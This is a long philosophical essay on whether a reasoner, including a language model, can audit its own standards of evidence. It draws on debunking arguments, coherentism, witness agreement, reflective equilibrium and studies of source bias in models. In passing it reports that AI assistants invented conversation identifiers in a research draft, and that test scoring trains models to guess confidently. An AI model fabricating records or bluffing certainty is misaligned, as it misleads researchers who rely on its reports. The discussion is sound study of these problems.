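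Suppose, for illustration, that unprimed people judge such data correctly 90% of the time and primed people 50% of the time. Someone with an even chance of having been primed should then expect to be right 70% of the time. If 70% of the participants were primed, the figure falls to 62%.

Vavova's general rule is that you must revise your confidence, as far as you can, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. Cohen had such a reason, because he thought the two schools equally good, yet their students reached opposite conclusions. At least one school was therefore leading its students astray, and it could have been his. He would have been better placed to judge which if he had known, for example, that Quine was charismatic and his Oxford counterpart A. J. Ayer was a bore, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher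 uncritically.

Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that many people need not revise their beliefs when they learn where their standards came from. The argument relies on permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. One scientist may give more weight to simplicity and another to explanatory power, and both may be rational. If a religious upbringing gave you one rational set of standards and a secular upbringing would have given you another, learning this does not show that your belief is irrational.

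Schoenfield answers the worry that learning where a belief came from shows it is as likely to be false as true. She imagines a perfectly rational thinker, alone in a cave, who concludes that God exists while knowing that atheism would have been an equally rational conclusion. If he sets his reasoning aside, he has no grounds for expecting to have chosen the true conclusion. A rule that made him give up his belief for that reason would forbid belief in every permissive case, where the evidence rationally allows more than one conclusion, with or without an irrelevant influence, so permissivists have to reject it.

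This defence works only for standards that are rational. A system that audits a rule such as "one positive study is enough" is trying to find out whether the rule is rational, so it cannot assume that the rule is. Vavova also points out that even a permissivist can get evidence that they have broken their own standards.

Schoenfield is less sure about Cohen than about people with a religious upbringing. Cohen already had standards when he arrived at Oxford, and the belief he acquired there may conflict with them. Beliefs from early childhood are less likely to conflict with a person's other beliefs, because they helped to shape them. If that is right, a search for internal conflict will tend to find beliefs acquired late and miss those acquired early. In a language model, it might find a habit that a short round of fine-tuning added more easily than one that the model absorbed throughout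 pretraining.

### Christensen's Independence principle

All these arguments need an account of what makes a reason independent. The best-known account comes from the debate about disagreement, where Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011) states a principle called Independence. According to this principle, when I decide how far another person's opinion on a question should change mine, I should assess that opinion without relying on the reasoning behind my own.

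Suppose a friend and I split a restaurant bill of $71.20, add a 20% tip and round up to the nearest dollar. We are equally good at mental arithmetic. I get $43 for each share and she gets $45. I should become much less sure of my answer, and I cannot dismiss hers on the grounds that the answer is $43.

My answer is correct, since half the bill with the tip is $42.72. Christensen uses this to show why I must set my reasoning at least partly aside. The arithmetic makes any other answer impossible, so if I gave it full weight, no evidence that I might have made a mistake could count against my answer. I could ignore my friend, the wine I had drunk and any number of expert mathematicians. Such evidence is called higher-order evidence because it concerns whether my reasoning was sound, not the question I was reasoning about.

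The principle lets me use some facts about my reasoning. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One’s Own (Epistemic) Case*, distinguishes relying on a piece of reasoning from using facts about it. If I had worked out the bill several times on paper and with a calculator, I could keep most of my confidence when my friend announced $45. Two sober people who check that carefully almost never disagree, so one of us is probably joking or unwell, and I can rule that out more easily for myself than for her. I could have made this argument before I saw the bill, so it doesn't rely on my calculation being right.

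A harder example is a multiple-choice test with decoy answers that look right at first. I reject an answer that seems to be a decoy, but my equally able friend chooses it. I can reasonably think she fell for the trick. Now suppose the test also contains correct answers that look like decoys, and that in past disagreements of this kind my friend was right as often as I was. I can no longer dismiss her answer, although my mathematical reasoning is the same. So the usual success of people in my position, not the mathematics, justified my confidence in the original case.

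A language model, too, can use facts about its reasoning. Given that it gets 60% of problems of a certain kind right, it might lower its confidence accordingly. But someone must have scored those problems without using the standard in question. If the model scored its own answers, it would be like Vogel's driver, who checked her fuel gauge against its own readings.

Philosophers still disagree about how to state the principle. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives counterexamples to Christensen's version and proposes a revised one. Christensen also admits it is hard to say how much of a person's thinking lies "behind" a belief, because almost anything we believe may indirectly support that belief.

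### When the doubt covers every standard

Christensen imagines a stranger in a foil hat who says that most people are deluded and that Elvis told him so through a waffle. The stranger rejects nearly everything I believe, including that I am sane. If I set aside everything he disputes, I have almost nothing left to assess him with.

Whether I should revise my beliefs then depends on where the burden of proof lies. Christensen considers a rule that I must revise my beliefs unless I have independent reason to think I am more reliable than the stranger. I could not meet this demand, so I would have to give up nearly all of them. Christensen prefers a rule that I must revise only to the extent that I have independent reason to think the stranger is as reliable as I am. I have no such reason, so I can keep my beliefs.

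Vavova makes the same choice. In one version of Cohen's story, all his beliefs rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To assess the distinction independently, he would have to set aside everything he believes, and he would then have no way to assess anything. Vavova's rule does not require him to revise his beliefs, because he has no independent evidence of error.

This avoids scepticism but makes self-audit less effective. The more of a system's thinking rests on a faulty standard, the less independent material it has to detect the fault, and the less Vavova's rule requires it to revise. An audit could therefore catch a faulty minor rule about citing journals but miss a fault in the system's whole way of weighing evidence. Vavova does not present her rule as an answer to doubts about everything at once, so passing the audit is no evidence that the system's deepest standards are sound.

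In the 1990s, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, has reason for this kind of total doubt. Natural selection favours useful behaviour, and false beliefs can produce it. A man who wants a tiger to eat him, but always thinks the tiger in front of him is unlikely to do it, will run away just as fast as a man who is afraid. Plantinga concludes that if naturalism and evolution are true, the probability that our faculties are reliable is low or impossible to estimate, so anyone who accepts both should distrust all their beliefs, including those two.

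The main reply is that such lucky combinations work only in isolated cases. Animals that reason have to combine beliefs and act on them in new situations, where mostly true beliefs are a much more dependable guide than a different useful error for each occasion. The reply is more convincing for beliefs about tigers than about metaphysics. Schechter finds this kind of explanation reassuring because it shows why selection would have favoured correct standards. But we have to judge it with our evolved faculties, so it cannot remove a doubt about all of them.

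### Yudkowsky on examining a mind with itself

In the essay "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, accepts that we cannot avoid using our standards of reasoning to judge those same standards. He asks why he trusts induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, and Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. The answer is that they have worked well so far, which is itself an inductive argument. He recommends questioning every assumption with the best reasoning one currently has, because there is nothing else to use. Even someone who decided to trust a computer program instead would be using their own judgement to make that decision.

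This differs from bootstrapping when one part of a person's thinking can contradict another. Someone who trusts confident experts may record the experts' forecasts and find that most were wrong. Like Roxanne's check with an independent dipstick, this test could have either supported the trust or undermined it. Induction can fail such a test too, because if most inductive predictions had turned out false, there would be inductive grounds for not relying on induction.

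The difference disappears when people have to judge their most basic standards by those same standards. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that think an event is less likely to happen again the more often it has happened. When someone points out that their method has always failed, they reply that it is therefore due to succeed. Their method passes its own test, as good inductive reasoning does in a world like ours, where it has worked. Yudkowsky's essay is therefore more convincing as advice about how to proceed than as a reason to believe that one's standards are correct.

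### Claude's endorsement of its own constitution

Anthropic, which develops Claude, faced a practical version of this problem in 2026. It published a constitution that describes the values and character it wants Claude to have, explains its reasons, and says it hopes Claude will agree with them. Anthropic also trains Claude on this document. It acknowledges in the constitution that this training shapes Claude's endorsement, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it has got things right. It also says that it wants to know where Claude disagrees and that its decisions might change as a result.

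Bayes' theorem shows why it can make sense to discount Claude's agreement with its constitution and still ask whether it disagrees. Suppose the odds are even that the constitution is sound, and that after training Claude would endorse a sound one 99% of the time and a flawed one 95% of the time. These figures are invented to represent training that produces agreement almost regardless of the constitution's quality. Claude's endorsement then raises the probability that the constitution is sound from 0.50 to 0.51, while an objection lowers it to 0.17.

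The objection is such strong evidence of a flaw only because, on these figures, Claude is five times as likely to object to a flawed document as to a sound one. If Claude's objections came from random failures of training, they would be equally likely whether or not the document was flawed, and so would be no evidence of a flaw. To find out which is true, Anthropic could plant known flaws in some versions of the document, train a copy of the model on each version, and compare how often the copies object.

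## When agreement between witnesses is evidence

Several unreliable witnesses can make a strong case together if they tell the same story without consulting one another. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 that a witness who invents a story has a huge number to choose from, so two inventors are very unlikely to hit on the same one. He compared such a coincidence to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a large lot. If the witnesses are telling the truth, we would expect them to agree.

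Lewis also applied the idea to memory. Nobody can revisit the past to check a memory, but a person can notice that many memories fit together. A system that audits itself is in a similar position when it compares its answers with one another.

Laurence BonJour used Lewis's witnesses in 1985 to defend coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. If every belief needs a reason and every reason needs another, the chain seems to go on for ever or return to where it started. BonJour's answer to this old puzzle was that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and depends on the system being coherent. The obvious objection is that a good novel is coherent too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* adds that for any coherent system we can imagine others, equally coherent, that contradict it.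 The same worry applies to labelling data by searching for the answers that fit together best.

BonJour's answer relied on beliefs that simply occur to us, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. He treated these beliefs as witnesses and held that if enough of them arose independently and agree, the only good explanation is that they are true. Lewis had thought that each report also needs some credibility of its own, and that memories without any would gain nothing by fitting together. BonJour disagreed, arguing that even habitual liars would eventually convince us if they agreed independently.

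### Ten suspects

Arithmetic can largely settle this dispute. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, imagines a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose that each witness names the culprit with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. A witness then names Smith with probability 0.3 if he is guilty and 0.7 / 9, or about 0.078, if he is innocent. By Bayes' theorem,

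P(Smith | one report) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.078) = 0.30

P(Smith | two reports) = (0.1 × 0.3²) / (0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.078²) = 0.62

Each witness is wrong 70% of the time, yet when two of them independently name Smith, he is probably guilty. BonJour was partly right, because reports that are each more likely false than true can together make a claim probable.

But these witnesses are still three times as accurate as someone who picks a name at random. A witness who is right only 10% of the time does no better than chance, and names Smith just as often when he is innocent as when he is guilty. Roche notes that 20 such witnesses could all name Smith and the probability that he is guilty would stay at 0.10. Witnesses who are right less than 10% of the time are less likely to name Smith if he is guilty than if he is innocent, so their agreement is evidence of his innocence.

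| Witnesses who name Smith | One report | Two reports | Three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 50% of the time, independent | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Right 30% of the time, independent | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Right 30% of the time, later ones copy the first | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Right 10% of the time, independent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right 5% of the time, independent | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

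Agreement therefore needs two things to count as evidence for a claim: some initial credibility in each report, and some independence between them.

Michael Huemer proved the point about credibility in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Let A be a claim and E₁ and E₂ two reports of it. The proofs assume conditional independence, which means that once we fix whether A is true, one witness's report makes the other's neither more nor less likely. The odds of A after both reports are then

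[P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | not A)]

If a report on its own leaves the probability of A unchanged, the witness must be equally likely to make it whether A is true or false. The last two fractions are then both 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing, no matter how many witnesses we add.

A witness who is as likely to lie as to tell the truth still has some credibility when there are ten suspects, because only one of the ten possible answers is true. Such a witness is five times as accurate as a guesser, and when two of them agree, the probability that they are right rises to 0.90. Roche explains that this result can seem wrong because even odds of lying sound like no credibility. A witness has no credibility only if they are nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth.

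Roche uses this to defend coherentism. He thinks we should test the theory on a person whose reliability we know nothing about, and he suggests treating that ignorance as even odds that the person's belief-forming processes are reliable. On that assumption, coherence can strongly support the person's beliefs. But the assumption is generous, because it gives each belief considerable credibility before any two of them agree. A system that audits its own standards is testing whether its beliefs deserve that credibility.

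### Several copies of the same newspaper

If the second witness only repeats what the first one said, the second report was certain to match, so the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 0.30. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to check by picturing the page of the timetable. The picture comes from the memory that is in doubt, so it can't confirm that memory. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

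Witnesses can also fail to be independent even if they have never spoken to one another. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the police held a line-up in which only Smith wore handcuffs, and that everyone who saw such a line-up would pick him, guilty or not. If there was no such line-up, the witnesses are independent and each is right 30% of the time, as before. One report naming Smith then raises the probability of his guilt from 0.10 to just 0.16. A second matching report lowers it to 0.13, and a third to 0.11.

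The extra reports weaken the case against Smith because they are stronger evidence that the line-up was unfair than that he is guilty. Two of them raise the probability that the line-up was unfair from 0.20 to 0.95. A detective who assumed the witnesses were independent would overrate their agreement and calculate a 0.86 probability of Smith's guilt after three reports, much as Roxanne would overrate a dipstick that copies her fuel gauge.

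A trained system's answers are more like these witnesses than like Lewis's. If training has given the system a habit of trusting confident prose, that habit can push many of its answers in the same direction, so their agreement will partly reflect the habit. This matters for majority voting, in which developers run a language model several times and keep its most common answer.

### Whether more coherence makes truth more likely

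Witnesses can agree simply by naming the same suspect, but beliefs often fit together more loosely, as when one explains the others. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that adding a belief to a set can make the set more coherent while making it less likely that all the beliefs in it are true.

The Stanford entry illustrates their argument with an animal called Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly, since most birds can fly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both could be true. But Rick's claim could also be false. Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals in a zoo, 20 of which are flightless birds, including 12 penguins. Jane's and Carl's claims then have a 2% chance of both being true, but there is only a 1.2% chance that all three claims are true.

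In *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, Merricks (1995) accepted that Klein and Warfield had proved their point about sets of beliefs, but he still defended the coherentist. In 2002, Luc Bovens and Olsson found a weakness in Klein and Warfield's argument. Those percentages are the chances before anyone has said anything about Tweety, but we should use the chances given that three people have made these claims.

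Doing so can reverse the result. Suppose the zoo also has 480 birds that fly, 490 other animals that cannot fly and 10 bats. Each informant makes their claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, independently of the others. Once Jane and Carl have made their claims, the chance that both are right is 7.6%. Once Rick has made his as well, the chance that all three are right is 16%. Adding the penguin claim made the set more coherent and more likely to be entirely true.

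Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal, as coherentists would like. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005. Both proofs assume that every report has some credibility and that the reports are conditionally independent, which favours coherence. They also assume that a set's coherence depends only on the contents of the reports and how probable those contents are, and they compare sets whose witnesses are equally reliable.

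Bovens and Hartmann describe two sets of three claims each. When the witnesses are fairly unreliable, one set is more likely to be true than the other, but the order reverses when the witnesses are more reliable. So if a measure ranks one set as more coherent, there is a level of reliability at which the lower-ranked set is more likely to be true.

Olsson's strategy needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. For example, suppose each witness either knows who the culprit is and says so, or names a suspect at random. Their agreement is more striking if there are ten suspects than if there are two. Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure that divides the probability that both reports are true by what that probability would be if their contents were unrelated. The agreement scores 10 with ten suspects and 2 with two.

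If half of all witnesses know the culprit, a suspect named by two witnesses is guilty with probability 0.93 when there are ten suspects and 0.90 when there are two. Agreement on one of ten suspects is more striking, and here it is also better evidence. If only 5% of witnesses know, the probabilities are 0.21 and 0.55, so the order is reversed. A coherence measure can avoid ranking the two cases wrongly by giving both the same score, but then it cannot tell them apart. One well-known measure divides the probability that both reports are true by the probability that at least one is, so perfect agreement always scores 1. Olsson's theorem shows that any coherence measure that distinguishes such cases will sometimes rank them in the wrong order.

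### Huemer's reply

Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, called it "a powerful challenge" to coherentism. He later decided that coherentists could answer the challenge, and that his own 1997 proof had assumed too much. In a summary of his 2011 paper *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he rejects several of the assumptions.

Huemer denies that coherence depends only on what the reports claim. Two witnesses who each assert A and one witness who asserts A twice give reports with the same contents, but only the two witnesses provide the kind of agreement that coherentists care about. He also thinks the proofs do not hold enough things equal, because two sets should be compared only if each claim in one was initially as probable as its counterpart in the other. Comparing a case with ten suspects to a case with two breaks this rule, because each suspect's initial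 probability of guilt is 0.1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Under Huemer's stricter rule, the proofs fail. In his Stanford entry, Olsson warns that if coherentists keep adding conditions of this kind, they may end up making coherence favour truth by definition.

In reply to the proof about credibility, Huemer points out that conditional independence is a stronger condition than coherentists need. They need only that, given that one witness has asserted A, the other is more likely to assert it if A is true than if A is false. Suppose that when A is true, both witnesses assert it half the time and both stay silent the other half. When A is false, each decides whether to assert it by tossing a coin. Each witness then asserts A half the time whether or not it is true, so one report alone is worthless as evidence. But both assert A in half of the true cases and only a quarter of the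 false ones, so if the odds were even to begin with, two reports raise the probability of A to 0.67.

Their joint silence also raises the probability of A to 0.67, and Huemer accepts that coherentists would not want this. He therefore redefines what it means for a single witness to have no credibility. On his new definition, the probability of A should not change if one witness asserts A and the other does not. This definition removes the unwanted result and is consistent with probability theory.

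But Huemer's new definition also seems to concede Lewis's point. After one witness has reported A, agreement from the second would raise the probability of A, and a failure to agree would leave it unchanged. The probability of A after one report is the average of these two results, so it is higher than the starting probability. On this definition, the first report therefore already counts for something before the second arrives, which is what Lewis meant by initial credibility. Huemer still does not find coherentism plausible. Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, instead argues that the proof does not apply when witnesses also agree on incidental details.

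If Olsson is right, a system that examines only the content of its own answers can measure how well they fit together, but a better fit does not guarantee that they are more likely to be true. If Huemer is right, the system cannot even tell how coherent its answers are without knowing where they came from.

A better fit may still be a useful sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, by almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one. Poor fit is also informative, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, and a contradiction is therefore a good reason to look for an error.

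### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have turned this use of coherence into a method. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference by adjusting them to fit the inferences we accept and giving up inferences that break rules we are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in 1971 and called the result reflective equilibrium. Knight writes in *Reflective Equilibrium* that it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

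In Rawls's version, a person starts with considered judgements, which are made calmly, with adequate information and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for principles that would explain these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises one of them, and continues until the principles and judgements agree. In narrow reflective equilibrium, the starting judgements change very little. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from other fields, and may have to give up any judgement.

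The migraine example from the start shows how the method can change a system's standards of evidence. Suppose a system accepts the rule that one published positive study is enough to show that a treatment works, but also judges that a study of 24 people who felt better after taking homeopathic pills proves nothing. These conflict, so the system has to give up the rule or accept that the pills work. In wide equilibrium, it would also consider what statisticians have found about patients who improve without treatment, which should count against the rule.

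The statistics can support a judgement only if the system accepts them independently of that judgement. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version after Rawls, made this a requirement. Knight illustrates it with someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle to that effect. The person then defends the principle with two theories, that nobody should be badly off except through their own free choice and that nobody's choices are free. Together the theories imply the principle. But if the original conviction is the person's only reason for believing that choices are unfree, the theories add no support, just as the second copy of Wittgenstein's newspaper does not confirm the first.

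Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that reflective equilibrium starts from judgements people feel sure of, but feeling sure of a judgement doesn't show that it is credible. If the initial judgements aren't credible, making them consistent only makes people's prejudices more consistent. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath similarly argued in 2010 that someone could believe, calmly and with full information, that killing people at random is morally required, and Rawls's conditions would count this as a considered judgement. They concluded that the method should exclude unjustified judgements from the start.

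Defenders reply that nobody can decide which judgements are unjustified without relying on some theory of justification, and that this theory should itself be tested against everything else. They also say that critics underestimate the process, because a person who has tested a view against many cases, rival principles and background theories usually has a more credible view than someone who has not. Knight accepts that a person with an unwavering commitment to random killing might still hold it at the end of the process, and compares this person to a scientist who follows correct procedure but will not give up creationism.

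The reply is reasonable, but it depends on how much of the background is sound. Suppose a reasoner has three rules for answering yes-or-no questions, each right with probability q, and their errors are independent. When two rules agree and one dissents, the chance that the dissenter is wrong is

q²(1 − q) / [q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)²] = q

A reasoner who overrules the dissenter will be correct in 90% of these conflicts if each rule is right 90% of the time, but will discard the correct answer in 90% of them if each rule is right only 10% of the time. The reasoner ends up equally consistent either way, and can't tell from the conflict itself whether q is 0.9 or 0.1.

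More reflection does not necessarily improve the rules, either. Knight describes a 2015 experiment in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgements. Neither expertise on the topic nor encouragement to reflect reduced the effect. Defenders of wide equilibrium can answer that philosophers who know about this result can now allow for it. But philosophers learned of it from an experiment that compared people who saw the dilemmas in different orders. Each participant saw only one order, and could have kept adjusting principles to judgements without noticing that a different order would have changed those judgements.

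## How models rate the same argument from different sources

Researchers can test whether an author's identity influences a language model by giving it the same text under different authors' names. Schwitzgebel and Cushman similarly found a hidden influence on philosophers by changing only the order and wording of their dilemmas. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. The models generally agreed with one another when no author was named, but their agreement with a statement fell when the researchers attributed it to "a person from China". In one case, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%.

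Germani and Spitale call this anti-Chinese bias. Michele Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, suggests a narrower explanation. According to the model's output, a Chinese author could be expected to support the Chinese government's position, so the statement may have scored lower because it was not what the author was expected to say. That would lower the scores only of unexpected statements, not of everything a Chinese author wrote, as a general bias would.

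### One model, two opposite norms

Loi, of the University of Milan, first explored this idea in 26 automated conversations. In most of them, one model prompted another to rate the strength of a short policy argument from 0 to 1. The first model then presented the same text six more times, attributing it to "policy researchers" and to various politicians, think tanks and campaign groups. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the ratings in 15 conversations and GPT-4o in 11.

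In one conversation, Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on government borrowing. It gave the argument 0.65 both without a source and when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscally conservative former finance minister. The rating fell to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to Saskia Esken of the centre-left Social Democrats, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual stance. In another conversation, a surprising source led Sonnet 4 to give a higher rating. Its rating of an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Lindner, on the grounds that the economic case must be strong if it had persuaded a fiscal conservative.

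The model also wrote in support of opposite norms. After giving the same rating seven times in one conversation, it wrote that an argument's strength should depend on its reasoning and evidence, not on who makes it. After its ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.75 in another, it wrote that this was a reminder of "how important it is to consider the source". Each norm is sensible in some circumstances, but the model did not specify which.

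Loi draws only a hypothesis from these conversations. The model could nearly always see its earlier ratings, so the order of the requests may have caused some of the changes. The logs also don't show why eight conversations produced seven identical ratings. A model that audited itself this way might wrongly take identical ratings as proof that it ignores sources.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that the model could not see its previous ratings. Loi had used AI assistants to compile the results, and one draft contained invented conversation identifiers. A stronger model produced a replacement, which seemed correct because it agreed with the project's lab book. But the lab book was also a compilation, so the agreement did not show that either was correct. Loi's AI assistants found the remaining errors when they extracted the ratings again from the original logs, using two separately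 written programs, and read the conversations.

### Separating dislike of a source from poor fit

Loi then tested the hypothesis in *The Argument and the Letterhead*, a study whose design was public in advance. It used six fixed texts, two with opposite positions on each of three topics: American AI policy, the German borrowing limit and Swiss nuclear power. Six systems produced 2,976 usable ratings. Each rating came from a separate request, so no system had access to its ratings of the same text when attributed to another source.

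For the study's main result, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated two arguments about AI policy, each attributed separately to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and College Republicans, a conservative student organisation.

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

To see why the study crosses two sources with two texts, suppose that each rating is the sum of three parts: the quality of the text, a general liking for the source, and the fit between them. Subtracting one source's rating from the other's removes the quality of the text, which is the same in both. If fit plays no part, the remaining difference is the same for both texts, because it reflects only how much more the model likes one source. Subtracting one difference from the other therefore removes general liking too, and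 leaves what statisticians call the interaction:

interaction = (0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301

In Sol's ratings, CODEPINK lost 0.28 on the national-security argument but scored slightly higher than College Republicans on the civil-rights argument. A general bias against CODEPINK should have lowered both scores by about the same amount.

This calculation assumes that liking adds a fixed amount to the score. If dislike of CODEPINK lowered scores less for strong arguments, the gap on the civil-rights text would also shrink. That effect would not put CODEPINK ahead, but its lead of 0.021 is too small to rule out this explanation.

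Loi considers poor fit a supported but unproven explanation. Sol's written evaluation included doubts that CODEPINK had really made the national-security argument. But Loi used written evaluations for only five pairs of sources, chosen after the data were collected, and a model's explanation may not describe what produced its score. The organisations also differ in familiarity, expertise and credibility, which the study did not vary separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated two German sources differently although Loi had placed both on the same side of the borrowing debate, so a uniform penalty for switching sides cannot explain all the results.

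Sonnet 4.5, Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each showed interactions above 0.05 on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and Jev, an evaluator that returned scores without explanations, stayed below 0.05 on every pair tested. They may still favor some sources, because a model that favored one source equally on both texts would have an interaction of zero.

A model could run this test on itself and find that it rated the same text 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. If only the argument should matter, the ratings should be equal, but the model still wouldn't know which one to change. Loi's study had no ratings without a source, so we can't tell from it whether CODEPINK lowered the rating or College Republicans raised it. If the source should matter, the gap might be right, or the CODEPINK rating might need to be the higher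 one, since support from an anti-war group could count in favour of a national-security argument. As in the migraine example, the model can choose between these two norms only by using another standard it learned in training.

### What sways models and what they say sways them

The mismatch Schuster and colleagues found between the sources models rate as credible and the sources they follow also appears with whole passages of text. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of real web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They measured how convincing a passage was by how often the model's answer agreed with it. Relevance to the question mattered most, and just adding a sentence that said the text was about the question made agreement more likely. Scientific references made little difference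 or even made agreement less likely. The models' ratings of single passages, from 1 to 5, barely matched which passages their answers agreed with.

Those models are now old, and later work suggests that labels can matter a lot. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that changing how a prompt described the sources shifted the answers of Gemma 4, an open Google model, about four times as much as changing the order of the documents. This need not contradict Wan and colleagues, who left out web addresses and dates and so tested how a passage was written more than who published it. Evidence can also fail to influence a model because the model never reads it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that models with a search tool often answered from the short previews in search results without opening the pages.

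The model's own name is the label that matters most for self-audit. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer about 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to them rather than to another source. But they corrected every wrong answer under either label, so a slight preference for their own work doesn't necessarily prevent correction. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) concludes that source labels bias people's judgements of fallacious arguments more than models', so people are not a neutral standard of comparison either.

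### Testing models against Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem offers a standard for evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of a source. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o become more confident given supporting evidence, less confident given contrary evidence, and neither given irrelevant evidence. The models passed only the first test consistently. On school maths problems, a correct explanation raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 0.74 to 0.998 and its accuracy from 8% to 95%. A misleading explanation also raised its confidence, to 0.93, but lowered its accuracy to 2%.

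Some of a model's confidence in wrong answers may be consistent with Bayes' theorem, because a model that believes a misleading explanation should become more confident in the answer the explanation supports. The response to irrelevant evidence is harder to justify. On science questions, giving GPT-3.5 an explanation from a different question lowered its confidence from 0.85 to 0.71 and its accuracy from 67% to 53%.

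Kim and colleagues also found that models expressed more confidence when evidence came from a more reputable source, even where the models' accuracy fell. They suspect that models handle bad evidence poorly because pretraining text is mostly correct and well justified, but they did not test this explanation. When researchers implant a belief through training, by contrast, source credibility has only a small effect.

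Newer models may do better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger models followed the theorem more closely, though every model tested changed its probabilities too little. Igoe and colleagues found that models reacted too much in a test with biological hypotheses, so there may be no single correction that a model could apply everywhere.

A model can partly check itself against Bayes' theorem without knowing the correct answer. *BASIL* (2025) describes a method in which researchers ask a model for its initial probability, for how likely the evidence would be if each possibility were true, and for its final probability. They then calculate the final probability from the model's other figures and compare it with the one the model gave.

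Suppose a model starts with even odds that the migraine extract works. It estimates that a small study without a comparison group would give a positive result 80% of the time if the extract works and 10% of the time if it does not. After a positive result, its probability that the extract works should be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. The check would flag an answer of 0.6 and pass an answer of 0.89. But many patients improve without treatment, so even a useless extract might give a positive result 70% of the time, and the probability should then be only 0.53. The check misses this error because it does not test the 10% estimate, where the faulty standard lies.

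### How grading teaches a model when to answer

A model also needs a standard for how sure it must be before it states something as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and testing set this standard too low. They say that a pretrained model will make some false statements because it cannot always tell them from true ones, and that developers then optimise the model for tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

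Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs three points, the expected score for answering with probability p of being right is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only when p is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how established tests are scored, because adding new tests for false statements would leave the old incentive in place. Partial credit for uncertainty may not be enough. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), WildBench gives some credit for uncertainty but still tends to rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor fabrications.

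Even a model with accurate probabilities can have this fault. It may correctly estimate a 30% chance of being right and answer anyway, because the tests rewarded answering. If it reviews the answer by checking for a better guess, it will keep the answer. Checking its confidence could reveal the low probability, but the model would still need a standard for how much confidence is enough.

### Should a model ignore the source?

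Loi proposes that developers write down the norms a model should use to judge evidence and sources, so that people can inspect, dispute and revise them. The rival policy, which Loi calls "Platonic", is to judge every argument on its reasoning and evidence alone. Loi accepts this policy for mathematical proofs, which a reader can check without knowing who wrote them. But models mostly deal with claims they cannot check directly, and the source of such a claim can be evidence of whether it is true.

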